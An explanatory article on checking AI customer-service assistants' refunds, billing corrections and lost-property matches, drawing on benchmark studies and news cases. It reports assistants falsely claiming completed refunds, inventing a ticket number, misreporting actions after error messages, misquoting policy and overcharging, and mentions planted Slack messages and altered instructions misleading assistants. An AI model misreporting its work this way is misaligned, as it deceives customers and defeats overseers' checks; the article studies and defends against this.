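# Checking refunds, billing corrections and lost-property matches made by AI assistants before the customer is told

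## What has to be checked, and against what

An AI customer service assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers customers in ordinary language and can also act on a company's systems. Companies use such assistants to issue refunds, correct bills and match lost belongings with found ones. The assistant acts through tool calls, which are requests to another system to read or change something. It then writes an outcome message telling the customer the result. Checking the transaction means comparing that message, before it goes out, with the entry in the records that settles what happened.

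An AI assistant may tell a customer that a task is done when the company's records show that it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and gives the example of an airline customer who asks to change her booking. The assistant replies that it has updated the reservation and sent a $686 refund to her card, but the airline's database holds no refund. A crash or a handover to a human leaves an unfinished task that somebody picks up, but here the chat closes as resolved, and the customer may find out weeks later from her card statement.

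According to KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, a home-warranty company's chatbot agreed to pay Robert Brown, a customer in Draper, Utah, $3,000 towards a new air conditioner, then told him several times that the payout "has been initiated". The money didn't come, and when he phoned, an employee told him that the AI had been running for about a week and was giving people wrong information. Brown got his check after a reporter contacted the company.

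### The path from request to message

A customer's request passes through a decision, a tool call, an entry in the company's records and, usually, an outside party such as a bank or a depot before the customer is told the outcome. A check at one of these points can easily miss a failure at another.

When a customer describes a problem, the assistant has to identify the particular charge, bill line or object involved. "You charged me twice" could refer to either of two $49.99 payments. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) works through a case of this kind with charges labelled C1 and C2. Before refunding C2, the assistant must establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it currently qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. Looking up C1 establishes none of this about C2, even when the figures match.

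The next thing to check is whether the company owes the customer anything and whether the transaction may go ahead. An assistant can get the rule wrong. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian case discussed in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days after his flight. He sent the form and a death certificate in time, but Air Canada refused, and the tribunal found the airline liable. No payment record was wrong, so a search of the payment system would not have found the error.

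The tool call may never run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes one way this happens. The software around a model normally runs in a loop in which the model writes an action, the software executes it, and the model writes its answer from the result. In Gurram's experiments, if the model wrote the action and the answer in a single output, the software took the answer and ended the run without executing the action. The reader then gets a fluent report of a result that no system produced. An assistant can also make the opposite error and pay twice, if it gets no reply and tries again.

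Even when a request reaches the system, the resulting record can be wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes partial execution, in which a system carries out only some of the steps in a compound request and may still return a success code. For example, a billing correction might remove a disputed charge but leave the late fee on it.

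The transaction then continues outside the company. A refund passes through the card network to the customer's bank, and a found item may pass through a depot or a courier. The company's record can therefore look correct when the customer has received nothing. *I'm a Million Miler* (Elliott, 2026) includes a complaint from an American Airlines customer whom a human agent had charged for duplicate tickets. The airline later showed a refund of $5,162 as processed, but no credit appeared on his card statement. In *HP sold me the wrong warranty* (Elliott, 2026), HP paid a customer's $40 refund into a bank account that he does not use.

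Even when all of that has gone well, the outcome message can give the wrong amount or describe a refund as finished when it is still pending, meaning in progress and able to fail. A reference number in the message is weaker proof than customers tend to think. KIRO 7's *A customer service bot said it filed this man’s help ticket* recounts how Facebook's support bot gave a man a case number for his complaint, then said, when he pressed it, that it had made the number up and had created no ticket. A reference number is evidence when it comes from the system that did the work, so Lin and colleagues require a refund notice to carry only the identifier that the refund itself returned.

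The check should happen before the customer is told, because the message can't be taken back. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) introduces a set of simulated services for testing assistants and classes sending an email as irreversible. A company can send a correction, but by then the customer may have spent the money or stopped pursuing it.

### Entitlement, permission and result

"Is this refund all right?" runs three questions together. Was the customer entitled to it? Did a person allow it? Did it happen?

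Approval is a person's decision to allow a transaction before it runs. Read-back is a fresh, read-only query of the records after the transaction to find out what happened. Neither establishes whether the customer was entitled to the transaction. A supervisor who approves the refund of C2 after reading the details of C1 has still approved it, and the records will then show that the refund of C2 went through without error. Lin and colleagues make the same point about the assistant, which can choose the right tool, charge and amount, and receive a success reply, without having established that the charge was a duplicate. If the refund turns out to be due, the assistant was right only by chance.

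Evidence that the customer is entitled to the money has to come from another source, such as the order, the contract, the tariff or the return policy, and a person or system has to collect it before the money moves. In a case described in *Help! Amazon said "yes" to a $179 refund* (Elliott, 2026), that step came late. Amazon promised a customer the refund in writing, then reversed it because the return window had closed. In Brown's warranty claim, the chatbot agreed to a sum that the company at first refused to honor, and it also reported a payout that he saw no sign of. A read-back could have exposed a missing payout, but it could not have shown whether the company owed him $3,000.

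A wrong message can also change what the customer is entitled to. Lawyers distinguish an agent's actual authority, which is what the company has permitted it to do, from its apparent authority, which is what a reasonable customer may infer it can do from how the company presents it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this distinction to chatbots that carry the company's branding and an official customer-service role, and asks why a customer would think of fact-checking one. Utah's director of consumer protection told KSL that a robot can "in most circumstances" represent a company. The outcome will depend on the jurisdiction and the facts, but a company may be held to a promise it never authorised.

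Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, makes a related distinction between checking that a change took place and confirming that it was the change somebody wanted. Park assigns the confirmation to a human or a separate critic program, on the principle that whoever executes a task should not approve it. This confirmation comes after the action, so it cannot replace approval, which has to come before.

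### Why the record outranks the assistant and the tool

Three kinds of evidence, not all equally good, can show what happened in a transaction: the assistant's own account, the reply from the tool it called, and a fresh read of the system of record. The system of record is the system whose entry is treated as the authoritative account of what happened.

The assistant's account is the weakest evidence, because the model generates it from the conversation so far and it may not reflect what happened in another system. Asking the assistant whether it is sure produces more text of the same kind. When the man with the Facebook complaint asked, the bot replied "I'm actually escalating it", but later retracted this. The retraction was no better as evidence than the claim, and only a search of the ticket system could have shown which was true.

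A tool's reply is better, since it at least comes from outside the model. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues explain its weakness using S for the true state of the world before an action, S′ for the true state afterwards, and r for the reply. The call is atomic if r accurately reports the change from S to S′, so that the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. In many real systems, calls are not atomic because the reply travels along one path (the response channel) and the change to the records is made along another (the effect channel). A network can lose or delay the reply while the change goes through.

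Li points out that an assistant gets the same timeout whether the request never ran, ran but the reply got lost, or is still on its way and will run later. A success reply is safer, but it can still be misleading. In one of the faults Li simulates, the network delivers a single request twice, so the service executes it twice while the assistant receives an ordinary success reply.

A fresh read shows what the record holds now, without relying on either account. It changes nothing, so anyone can repeat it without risk. The result has to be checked against a postcondition, which is the exact set of facts that must hold in the system of record for the transaction to count as done. For the airline customer, the record would have to show exactly one refund, for $686, against the right original payment and to the right card, with a status that matches the wording of the message.

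The read has limits of its own. Some systems answer queries from a copy that lags behind the original, and a delayed request may land after the query, so one empty result does not prove that nothing happened. The read also reaches no further than the system it queries. For the three transactions, that system is the following:

- For a refund, it is the payment processor's refund record. The support ticket and the order page only repeat what somebody or something entered there. Even the processor's record stops short of the customer's account, which her bank keeps.
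- For a billing correction, it is the billing ledger, the running list of charges, payments and credits on the account. A note saying "credit promised" is not a ledger entry, and a bill is a copy of the ledger as it stood on one date.
- For a found item, it is the custody log of the lost-property store, which records what the store holds, where it is and who handed it to whom. A matching program's suggestion is only a candidate match, a found item that nobody has yet confirmed by inspection.

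### The company's assistant and the customer's own

These checks require access to the relevant records. A company can let its own assistant, or preferably a separate checking program, query the processor, the ledger or the custody log. Customers also use AI to seek refunds. WSOC-TV's *‘Amazing’: Customer says AI helped her get refund* (2026) is about one who credits it with getting her money back. But a customer's assistant can read only what she can read, mostly the merchant's messages and her bank statement, and cannot query the merchant's system of record.

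It can still ask for details that somebody else can trace. For a card refund that has not arrived, Elliott advises getting written confirmation of the refund reference number, the date of issue and the last four digits of the receiving card, then asking the card issuer whether a credit is pending. The four digits would show if the refund went to the wrong card. Elliott treats a "processed" refund as a promise until the credit has posted, meaning that it appears on the account as a completed item.

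Without such details, the customer's side can only wait for a deadline to pass. HotNews.ro's *„Nu am cont. Cum să mă loghez?* relays a complaint to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from a customer who disputed a transaction by chat. The first agent promised to open a dispute and give a provisional credit within 48 hours, but nothing happened. A second agent confirmed that the dispute had never been opened and made the same promise, but could not supply a case number. Another 48 hours went by. Someone with access to the dispute system could have seen within minutes of the first chat that no dispute had been opened.

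The customer also has an advantage, because their assistant can read the bank statement and the merchant's assistant cannot. In the American Airlines case, the airline's records showed that a refund had been sent, but the refund did not appear on the customer's statement. Settling the matter required both records.

### How the three transactions differ

Refunds, billing corrections and lost-property matches need different amounts of care at different times, because they differ in how easily a company can undo a mistake and how long the result remains unsettled.

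| | Refund | Billing correction | Found item |
|---|---|---|---|
| System of record | Payment processor's refund record | Billing ledger | Custody log |
| Undoing a mistake | Hard once the money has left | Usually easy, by an opposite entry | Easy while the store holds the item, often impossible after handover |
| How long the result stays uncertain | Days, sometimes one or two billing cycles | Briefly in the ledger, until the next bill for the customer | Until someone inspects the item, and then until the owner has it |
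| Who can settle it | The customer's bank | The company | A person with the item in hand |

A refund stays uncertain longest after the company has processed it, when the company has the least control. According to Elliott, American Airlines allows seven business days to process a card refund, but the credit can take one or two billing cycles to appear on the statement. If the refund was a mistake, the company has to charge the customer again or ask her to return the money, and she may reasonably object to either.

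A billing correction mostly stays inside the company's own books, so errors in it are the easiest of the three to undo. Even if the ledger is right today, the customer has only the assistant's word for it until the next bill arrives. An error that is later undone can still count as a failure. Li counts a duplicate payment as one even when the assistant reverses it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". The extra charge may have overdrawn the customer's account in the meantime.

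A lost-property match has to be checked against the item itself, because the custody log can be accurate without showing who owns the item. The log may correctly place a black suitcase on a numbered shelf, but somebody has to open the case or compare a serial number to find out whether it belongs to the customer. A wrong match does little harm while the suitcase stays on the shelf. Once the store has handed it to the wrong person, the real owner may never get it back, and the log will show a properly completed return.

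## How often assistants report something that did not happen

Advani found 616 false successes in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, about 6%. The conversations come from tau2-bench, a public test in which one language model plays a customer and another works as the assistant, with tools to read and change the database of a mock airline, online shop or telecom provider. A program scores each run 1 if the database ended up as it should and 0 otherwise.

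The assistants ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and failed 1,730 of the tasks. Advani sorted these failures by the assistant's last message. In 616 runs, the assistant claimed the work was done. In 753, it admitted a problem, asked whether to go ahead or handed the customer to a person. In the other 361, the wording was too unclear to classify.

### The rate depends on what it is a share of

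Advani mostly gives false successes as a share of failures, which is 616 out of 1,730, or 35.6%. A company that wants to know how many wrong messages to expect needs the share of all conversations. The assistants failed 17.5% of their tasks, so they falsely claimed success in 6.2% of all conversations (0.175 × 0.356).

| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of conversations |
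|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

The telecom runs produced almost no false successes, which lowers the overall figure. A service that handles refunds and orders is more like the airline and the shop, so 10% is a better starting estimate than 6%.

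A customer who has just read "your refund has been processed" would want another figure, the chance that the message is false. If every successful run ended with a claim of completion, 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or about one in 14. The real figure is probably a little higher, because some tasks called for a refusal, and successful runs of those tasks would not have claimed completion.

False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for the two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The risk to customers also depends on how often each model fails. A model that fails 5% of its tasks and misreports 79% of those failures sends about as many false messages as one that fails 30% and misreports 13%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Advani found that it tended to use this reasoning to argue that the action should have worked, without checking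 the database.

### What the label counts

The count comes from a text search of the last message in each failed run. A run counts as a false success if that message contains a phrase such as "successfully", "has been" or "refund of $" and no phrase such as "I cannot" or "unable to process". The score covers the whole task, so the assistant may have completed the action it reported but failed at another part of the task.

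*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a customer who is returning two orders and wants each refund sent to the other order's payment method, or back to the original methods if the shop doesn't allow that. The assistant commits to the swap too early and ends with "Your return has been processed." The task fails because of where the refunds go, but the return itself may well have been processed. Advani's search would still label the run a false success.

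An assistant can also fail a run in which it made every change correctly. According to *GAUGE*, a study of how companies test their assistants (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an airline run in tau2-bench has to pass one check on the database and another on what the assistant told the customer. An assistant could therefore change a booking correctly, truthfully say so, and still fail because it left out a required figure.

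Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe a case from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The assistant rightly refused to cancel a simulated customer's ticket and offered her a new booking, which the airline's policy allowed. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before the assistant could make the booking. The run passed, but it would have scored zero if the assistant had made the booking and truthfully reported it, because the test treated any change to the database as a failure.

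Advani had a person read 100 of the runs labelled as false successes, and the person agreed with 92 of the labels. If the same share of all 616 labels is correct, the 6% rate falls to about 5.7% of conversations. Counting all 616 runs and the 361 unclear ones as false successes would raise it to 9.9%. The person saw the full transcript but had to classify how the assistant closed the conversation, so the check is better evidence of what the assistant said than of whether each claimed action took place.

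AppWorld, the second test Advani used, avoids most of this trouble because the assistant's claim and the score both cover the whole task. The assistants operate personal apps for email, payments and shopping, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field. They claimed success in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they made either claim. They claimed success 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their success claims were wrong.

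These alarming numbers come from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. They cover only two of four assistant designs, because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever had happened. The AppWorld results are evidence that false reports of success aren't a by-product of searching for certain phrases, but they are weak evidence of the rate in a current assistant.

### The telecom exception

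In telecom, false successes made up only 3% of failures, or 15 runs. The simulated customer there also has some control and can check the current state without relying on the assistant. Assistants may report more honestly when somebody can check, but this result alone doesn't show that.

Advani treats this as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain of this kind, has only 15 cases, and differs from the others in more than the customer's powers, since its tasks include fixing a device. The wording of the search may also matter, because it lists refunds, bookings and orders but nothing specific to phones. "Your mobile data is working again" would match neither pattern and count as unclear. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if every unclear telecom run were a false success, the telecom share would be 21%, less than half the airline's 45%.

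A customer who can see the result of the assistant's work may also catch an error before the conversation ends. This happens in software work, where the user can look at the files. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user who asked why a count of pending tasks had jumped from 6 to 14. The assistant listed the files, found ten and corrected its record. Users needed a median of three messages to sort out a misreport. A customer waiting for a card refund has nothing comparable to check for days.

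### Newer models

Several of the tau2-bench models now have successors. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on simulated versions of business systems such as Salesforce and Zendesk. Of 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 290 (12.6%) contained a false claim about what the assistant had done or what the records held, and all 19 models made at least one such claim.

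In a typical case, the assistant tried to change a record, received an error stating that the system had refused the request and nothing had changed, and then told the customer or a colleague that the change had been made. In one task, assistants had to add a note to a patient's support ticket and tell the clinic that the record was up to date. The system refused the note, but some assistants still told the clinic that the record was up to date.

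The labels here are better than Advani's because code compared each answer and each attempted change with the known facts, and a person confirmed every violation. The rate is less useful because Sadon and colleagues built each task around something likely to mislead an assistant, and their system blocked every change. Ordinary traffic should therefore produce fewer false claims. They also built the test on Eon's own product. The result does show that current models can misreport an action even after receiving an unambiguous error message.

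Access to the right record doesn't guarantee a correct report either. Another task asked assistants to look at two Slack channels and then report the status of a support ticket. Zendesk listed the ticket as solved, but the researchers had planted messages in both channels saying it was open again. Assistants reported the ticket as open in 47 of 57 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in all three of its runs, and in one of them noted that Zendesk still showed the ticket as solved.

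In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), another test with simulated customers, an assistant running on Muse Glimmer 30B never used a tool in 660 of 1,452 customer-service conversations. One customer asking about a refund got seven replies in a row that announced a look-up or a check, but no look-up or check took place. Gurram's experiments produced a similar result when the surrounding software skipped an action that the model had written. Here too, the software may have discarded tool calls that the model did make, but the customer would have seen the same replies either way.

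### Why a second model reading the transcript misses it

Many companies have another language model read the conversation and judge whether the assistant did its job. Advani tested five such judges with five sets of instructions on 295 transcripts. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

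The highest score for any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the assistant's closing message. Several combinations scored below 0.5. Lack of information doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since Sonnet scored 0.63 even with the full task specification, which the assistant never saw.

Confident wording swayed the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs that claimed completion as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs that admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. This is a problem for detecting false successes, in which the assistant claims to have completed a task that it did not complete.

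Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is much weaker evidence. The AppWorld set contained only failed runs, half with a false claim and half with an honest one, and the judge had to say whether the task was complete. The right answer was "no" every time, so a perfect judge would also have scored about 0.5.

Newer judges do better when given more information. Bodhwani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read both the conversation and the tool calls, then judge whether the assistant followed policy and solved the problem. It scored 0.73 at telling successes from failures. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. Part of the improvement probably comes from an easier test, since in many of the failures the assistant must have admitted that it couldn't help.

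*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) examined which evidence a judge needs. The study simulated a refund desk, took fully correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as paying the right refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. The reply to the customer stayed the same. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct originals just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

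When told to check every step, the same model caught all 200 faults of this kind and flagged none of 100 clean runs. It was much worse at checking the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, and the judge caught one of them every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts. His judges were small models and the faults were artificial, so the percentages won't carry over to a live service, but judges will probably still be better at checking the steps than the message.

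### Flagging conversations for review

Advani also trained a much simpler detector, which counts words and word pairs in the transcript and learns which ones go with false success. It scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. It takes about a millisecond per conversation, while a judge takes about four seconds.

A detector like this sorts conversations so that people can review the most suspicious ones. Applied to 10,000 conversations, of which about 700 are false successes, its test results work out as follows:

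| Conversations flagged | False successes found | False alarms | False successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 360 | about 140 | about 340 |
| 1,000 | about 500 | about 500 | about 200 |
| 2,000 | about 620 | about 1,380 | about 80 |

If 1,000 conversations are flagged, reviewers must read all of them to find 500 with false messages, and about 200 other customers are still left with a false message. The first 500 flags find the most false messages per conversation read. Flagging 2,000 conversations instead of 1,000 doubles the reading and finds only about 120 more.

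Live results would probably be worse, because the test set left out honest failures and unclear runs, and in real traffic some of the flags would go to these cases. The detector also depends on the vocabulary of the business it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to 0.67. A simpler version recovered to about 0.8 after training on 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business, so a company would need to collect and label its own examples.

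The detector identifies false successes better than the best judge, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.64, a measure that doesn't depend on how common false successes are. But Advani overstates the difference by claiming that the detector finds four to eight times as many for the same amount of review. The published figures imply that about 7% of the detector's test set were false successes, against about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, flagging a tenth of the conversations can find at most 22% of the false successes, however good the judge is.

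### Right result, wrong procedure

Each of these failures leaves the database in the wrong state or otherwise causes the run to fail its test. Cao and colleagues studied the runs that pass. They call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the right end state but breaks a rule on the way, misstates a policy or fact, claims an action it did not take, or ignores what the customer asked. By their count, 27% to 78% of successful tau-bench runs were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of retail runs, and in 58% it succeeded without a violation. The figures for Mistral-Large-3 were 68% and 16%.

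In one airline run, the assistant moved a customer to the right flights but told him that the second one left at 5:00 PM, although the tool had returned 23:00. In another, a customer with a regular membership kept insisting that she was a Gold member. The assistant had looked up her profile, but still described her as a Gold member in its summary when it passed her to a human colleague, which could have got her compensation that she wasn't due. A third customer agreed to pay $69, but the assistant charged $209.

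GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, which is a reason for caution. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline runs and agreed with about 95% of the flags. That makes the flags fairly trustworthy, but it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. The definition also counts an unnecessary transfer to a human the same as an overcharge, so the 78% corrupt figure doesn't mean that 78% of customers were harmed.

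### The satisfied customer

A company may not be able to rely on customer complaints to reveal an assistant's failures. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to read 150 tau2-bench conversations and rate how satisfied they would be as the customer. The raters were satisfied with 40 of the conversations, and 23 of those (57.5%) had failed, almost the same as the failure rate across all 150 (57.3%). The raters' satisfaction therefore did not help predict whether the assistant had done the work.

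The high failure rate comes from how the researchers chose the sample, so 57% doesn't estimate the rate in a real service. The raters weren't real customers, and they were told to rate how it felt to be served, not the mechanics. Asking customers "is your problem solved?" might work better, but only after they have had a chance to find out. Many real satisfaction surveys arrive at the end of the chat, when the customer knows only what the assistant has told her.

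In one retail run, a simulated customer asked how many T-shirt options the shop had and wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple one in size S. The assistant told him that "Both modifications have been completed successfully", and he ended the chat satisfied. But one pending order had not changed, and the assistant had got only 12 of 13 tool calls right. The human raters still gave the run 5.5 out of 7, and the judge that could see the tool calls gave it 7.

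A normal ending is also a poor sign of success. Bodhwani and colleagues found that 96.5% of 1,485 failed conversations ended normally, while 3.5% broke off partway. A dashboard that counts closed chats as resolved would report nearly all of these failures as resolved.

### What a read-back could have caught

Tau2-bench identifies failures largely by comparing the database after each run with the correct answer. A read-back makes the same comparison, but a company has no answer key, so it has to work out from the customer's request what the database should contain. How many errors the read-back catches depends mostly on how well the company does this.

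A query most reliably catches plain false reports of success, such as the airline's missing $686 refund, because the assistant's confident wording doesn't affect the query's result. It can also catch the $209 charge, but only if the postcondition includes the $69 the customer agreed to.

The T-shirt order is harder to check. If "both" meant two orders that the assistant had changed, comparing the message with the records would find no error, because the message doesn't mention the forgotten order. The check would have to use the customer's request, which covered "all pending T-shirt orders". In the 5:00 PM departure case, the booking was right but the message gave the wrong time, so only a check of each fact in the message against the record would expose the error.

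A read-back can't show whether the assistant checked eligibility before paying, because the faulty refunds Mohammadi describes can leave the same entries as correct ones. It also can't reveal a misquoted rule, such as the 48-hour free cancellation window that one of Cao and colleagues' assistants invented.

False statements about data and mismatches between words and actions were common in the corrupt airline successes that Cao and colleagues examined. They made up 24% of GPT-5's violations, 20% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 43% of Mistral-Large-3's, and a comparison with the records might have caught them. Breaking or misstating policy accounted for a larger share for each model, at 65%, 78% and 51% respectively.

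## When a person must approve or check the transaction

A read-back can show that a refund went out, but not whether the company owed it. Somebody has to judge that, and the company can bring in a person before the transaction runs, while the assistant is working, or after the customer has gone. *What Is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a guide from Fin, which sells a customer service assistant, describes all three and recommends mixing them according to the type of action. A company that chooses approval beforehand also has to decide whether every case needs it or only those above a limit.

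| Arrangement | What the person does | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | Decides before each transaction runs | Any wrong payment the reviewer spots | Slow, costly and tiring |
| Approval above a limit | Decides before large transactions run | Large wrong payments | Small ones go through unseen |
| Live supervision | Watches chats and takes over | Errors the supervisor notices in time | The money may go out before anyone reacts |
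| Sampling afterwards | Checks some completed cases | Repeats of the same error | The customer already has the wrong result |

Checking a random sample of refunds recovers little money. If a company issues 10,000 refunds a month and 2% are wrong, a reviewer who checks 500 will find about 10 of the 200 wrong ones. But the company can also use the sample to estimate how often the assistant gets refunds wrong, which it needs to know to set an approval limit.

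### Working out an approval limit

Reviewing a refund pays for itself if it saves more than the reviewer's time costs. The average saving is the amount of the refund, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong, the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and the share of the money that the company could not have got back later. The break-even amount is the refund at which this saving equals the cost of the review:

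break-even amount = review cost ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught × share of money not recoverable)

Suppose that a review takes three minutes and the reviewer costs $30 an hour, so each review costs $1.50. Suppose also that the assistant proposes a wrong refund 2% of the time, the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, and the company never recovers a wrong payment. A review would then save an average of 1.6% of the refund amount (0.02 × 0.80 × 1.00), so it would break even on a refund of about $94 ($1.50 ÷ 0.016). Reviewing a $200 refund would save $3.20 on average, while reviewing a $50 refund would save 80 cents, less than the cost of the review.

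The result moves a lot when one of the figures changes:

| Illustrative figures | Break-even amount |
|---|---|
| As above | $94 |
| The assistant is wrong 6% of the time | $31 |
| The reviewer catches only 40% of errors | $188 |
| The company recovers half of the money it pays out wrongly | $188 |
| A review takes ten minutes and costs $5 | $313 |

The company has to estimate the error rate from its own cases. Advani's 6% counts messages that claim work the assistant hadn't done, whereas the formula uses the share of proposed refunds that the company doesn't owe. Even a sample of 500 refunds leaves a wide range. If a reviewer finds 10 errors among them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.6%, which puts the break-even amount between about $50 and $170. Large refunds may also be wrong more often than small ones, so a company with enough data should calculate the rate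 separately for each range of amounts.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats each refund as a separate event. With a limit of $94, a customer could collect six $80 refunds in a month, or $480, without review. A fault in the assistant can do more damage. If someone changes its instructions and the assistant starts refunding a $60 fee to everyone who mentions the fee, it could issue 500 refunds overnight, at a cost of $30,000, without a reviewer seeing any of them.

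Cumulative limits deal with much of this. A company might require approval for any refund above $94, for any refund that takes a customer above $200 in 30 days, and for all refunds once the assistant has paid out $5,000 in a day. A customer who has already had refunds of $80 and $75 and now asks for $60 would reach $215, so her request goes to a person. The running total has to include refunds still waiting or in progress. Otherwise, if she asked for $40 in each of two simultaneous chats, the assistant could see a total of $155 in both and pay both refunds, taking her to $235. Keeping totals by order and by payment card also helps, because people can split a claim or open a second account.

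Fraud also makes the formula unreliable, because the 2% error rate won't hold once people learn where the limit is and start asking for $90 to stay below it. Checking a random share of the refunds below the limit makes this riskier for them and shows the company whether claims are bunching just under it.

The calculation also counts only the company's losses. If the assistant wrongly refuses a $40 refund, the company saves $40 and the formula shows no loss, though the customer may need the money for rent. Refusals therefore need sampling too. Lost property fits the formula worst because the owner bears the loss and a wrong handover is often permanent. House keys have almost no resale value, but giving them to a stranger could be far worse than overpaying a refund by $94.

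### Pausing the run

Approval only works if the software stops before it executes the tool call. The main toolkits for building assistants support this. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit, describes a run that pauses when a tool call needs approval, returns the pending call to the program, and then resumes from the same saved state. In the guide's example, a support assistant has a tool for cancelling orders. The model can call the tool to cancel order 123, but the cancellation doesn't run until a person approves it.

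An approval step can itself cause a false report of success if its options are misused. In LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, part of another such toolkit, a reviewer can approve a call, edit it, reject it or respond with a message. LangChain warns developers not to use "respond" for a refusal, because the software treats the message as a successful result from the tool. If a reviewer uses that option to type "not until the shoes come back", no refund is issued, but the assistant may tell the customer that the money is on its way.

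By default, LangChain collects all the calls from one turn and matches the reviewer's decisions to them by position. If the assistant proposes refunds of $20 and $400 together and the decisions come back in the wrong order, the wrong refund goes out. LangChain can instead pause separately for each call and have the program return each decision with the call's identifier, which is safer for payments. OpenAI's toolkit ties an approval to a single call unless the program chooses "always approve". According to OpenAI, that setting covers later calls to the same tool for the rest of the run, so approving a $20 refund this way would also approve a later one for $2,000.

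Quarkus' *Human-in-the-Loop Pattern*, a programming tutorial about a fictional car-rental company, shows how to build a complete approval step. An assistant proposes to scrap, sell, donate or keep a returned car, and a person must approve the proposal if the car is worth more than $15,000. If nobody answers within five minutes, the software reports a rejection. That default is sensible for protecting money, but a customer waiting for a refund shouldn't be told that someone refused it when nobody has made a decision.

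The tutorial's code also has a weakness that would be serious in a refund system. It files each pending request under the car's number. If the assistant proposes selling a car and then, before anyone has answered, proposes scrapping it, the new request waits for the decision on the old one. A person who approves the sale could therefore cause the car to be scrapped. The old request also stays open in the database after the five minutes run out, so a late click can mark a proposal as approved after the software has reported it as rejected.

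An approval should cover one exact transaction, so the system needs to store these details with it:

- the order and the particular charge
- the amount and currency
- the person and the card or account that will receive the money
- the reason for the refund and the evidence the reviewer saw
- the reviewer's name, the time of the decision and the time it expires

Suppose a reviewer approves a refund of $49.99 for the second of two charges, to the card that paid it. If the customer then asks for the money on another card, or the assistant raises the amount to $99.98 to cover both charges, the approval lapses and the new version goes back to the reviewer. The approval also lapses if a colleague refunds the same charge by phone before the money is sent. Just before paying, the service that sends the money should check that the refund still matches what the reviewer approved and that the charge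 hasn't already been refunded. It should accept each approval only once. If the model does this check instead, the company is again relying on what the assistant reports.

Cloudflare describes one kind of approval that can stay open for months or years and another that expires at a set time. An expiry suits refunds better, because the customer's order, return or bank details may change while the request is waiting. OpenAI advises developers to store a version marker with a saved request, since the model, its instructions or its tools may have changed by the time somebody answers.

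### What the reviewer should see

Many approval prompts don't contain enough information for a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle files, examined 290 reports of problems and attributed 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The typical prompt showed the command the agent was about to run but not its effect on the files.

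A refund screen may show only the command, such as "Refund $49.99 on order 123". The reviewer can judge the refund better if the screen adds that it would be the third on the order and would bring the total refunded to $149.97 out of $150. The screen should take these figures from the payment processor, and also show the customer's own words, the evidence for the claim and the rule that applies. The assistant's summary can go next to them to save the reviewer time.

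Without the original record, a reviewer can only check whether the summary sounds plausible. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for people who delegate work to an agent and must either rely on its report, which may be inaccurate, or read the log of its actions. The log can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe a participant who ordered food through a web-browsing assistant and believed its log, which listed three items as added to the cart when the cart held only two.

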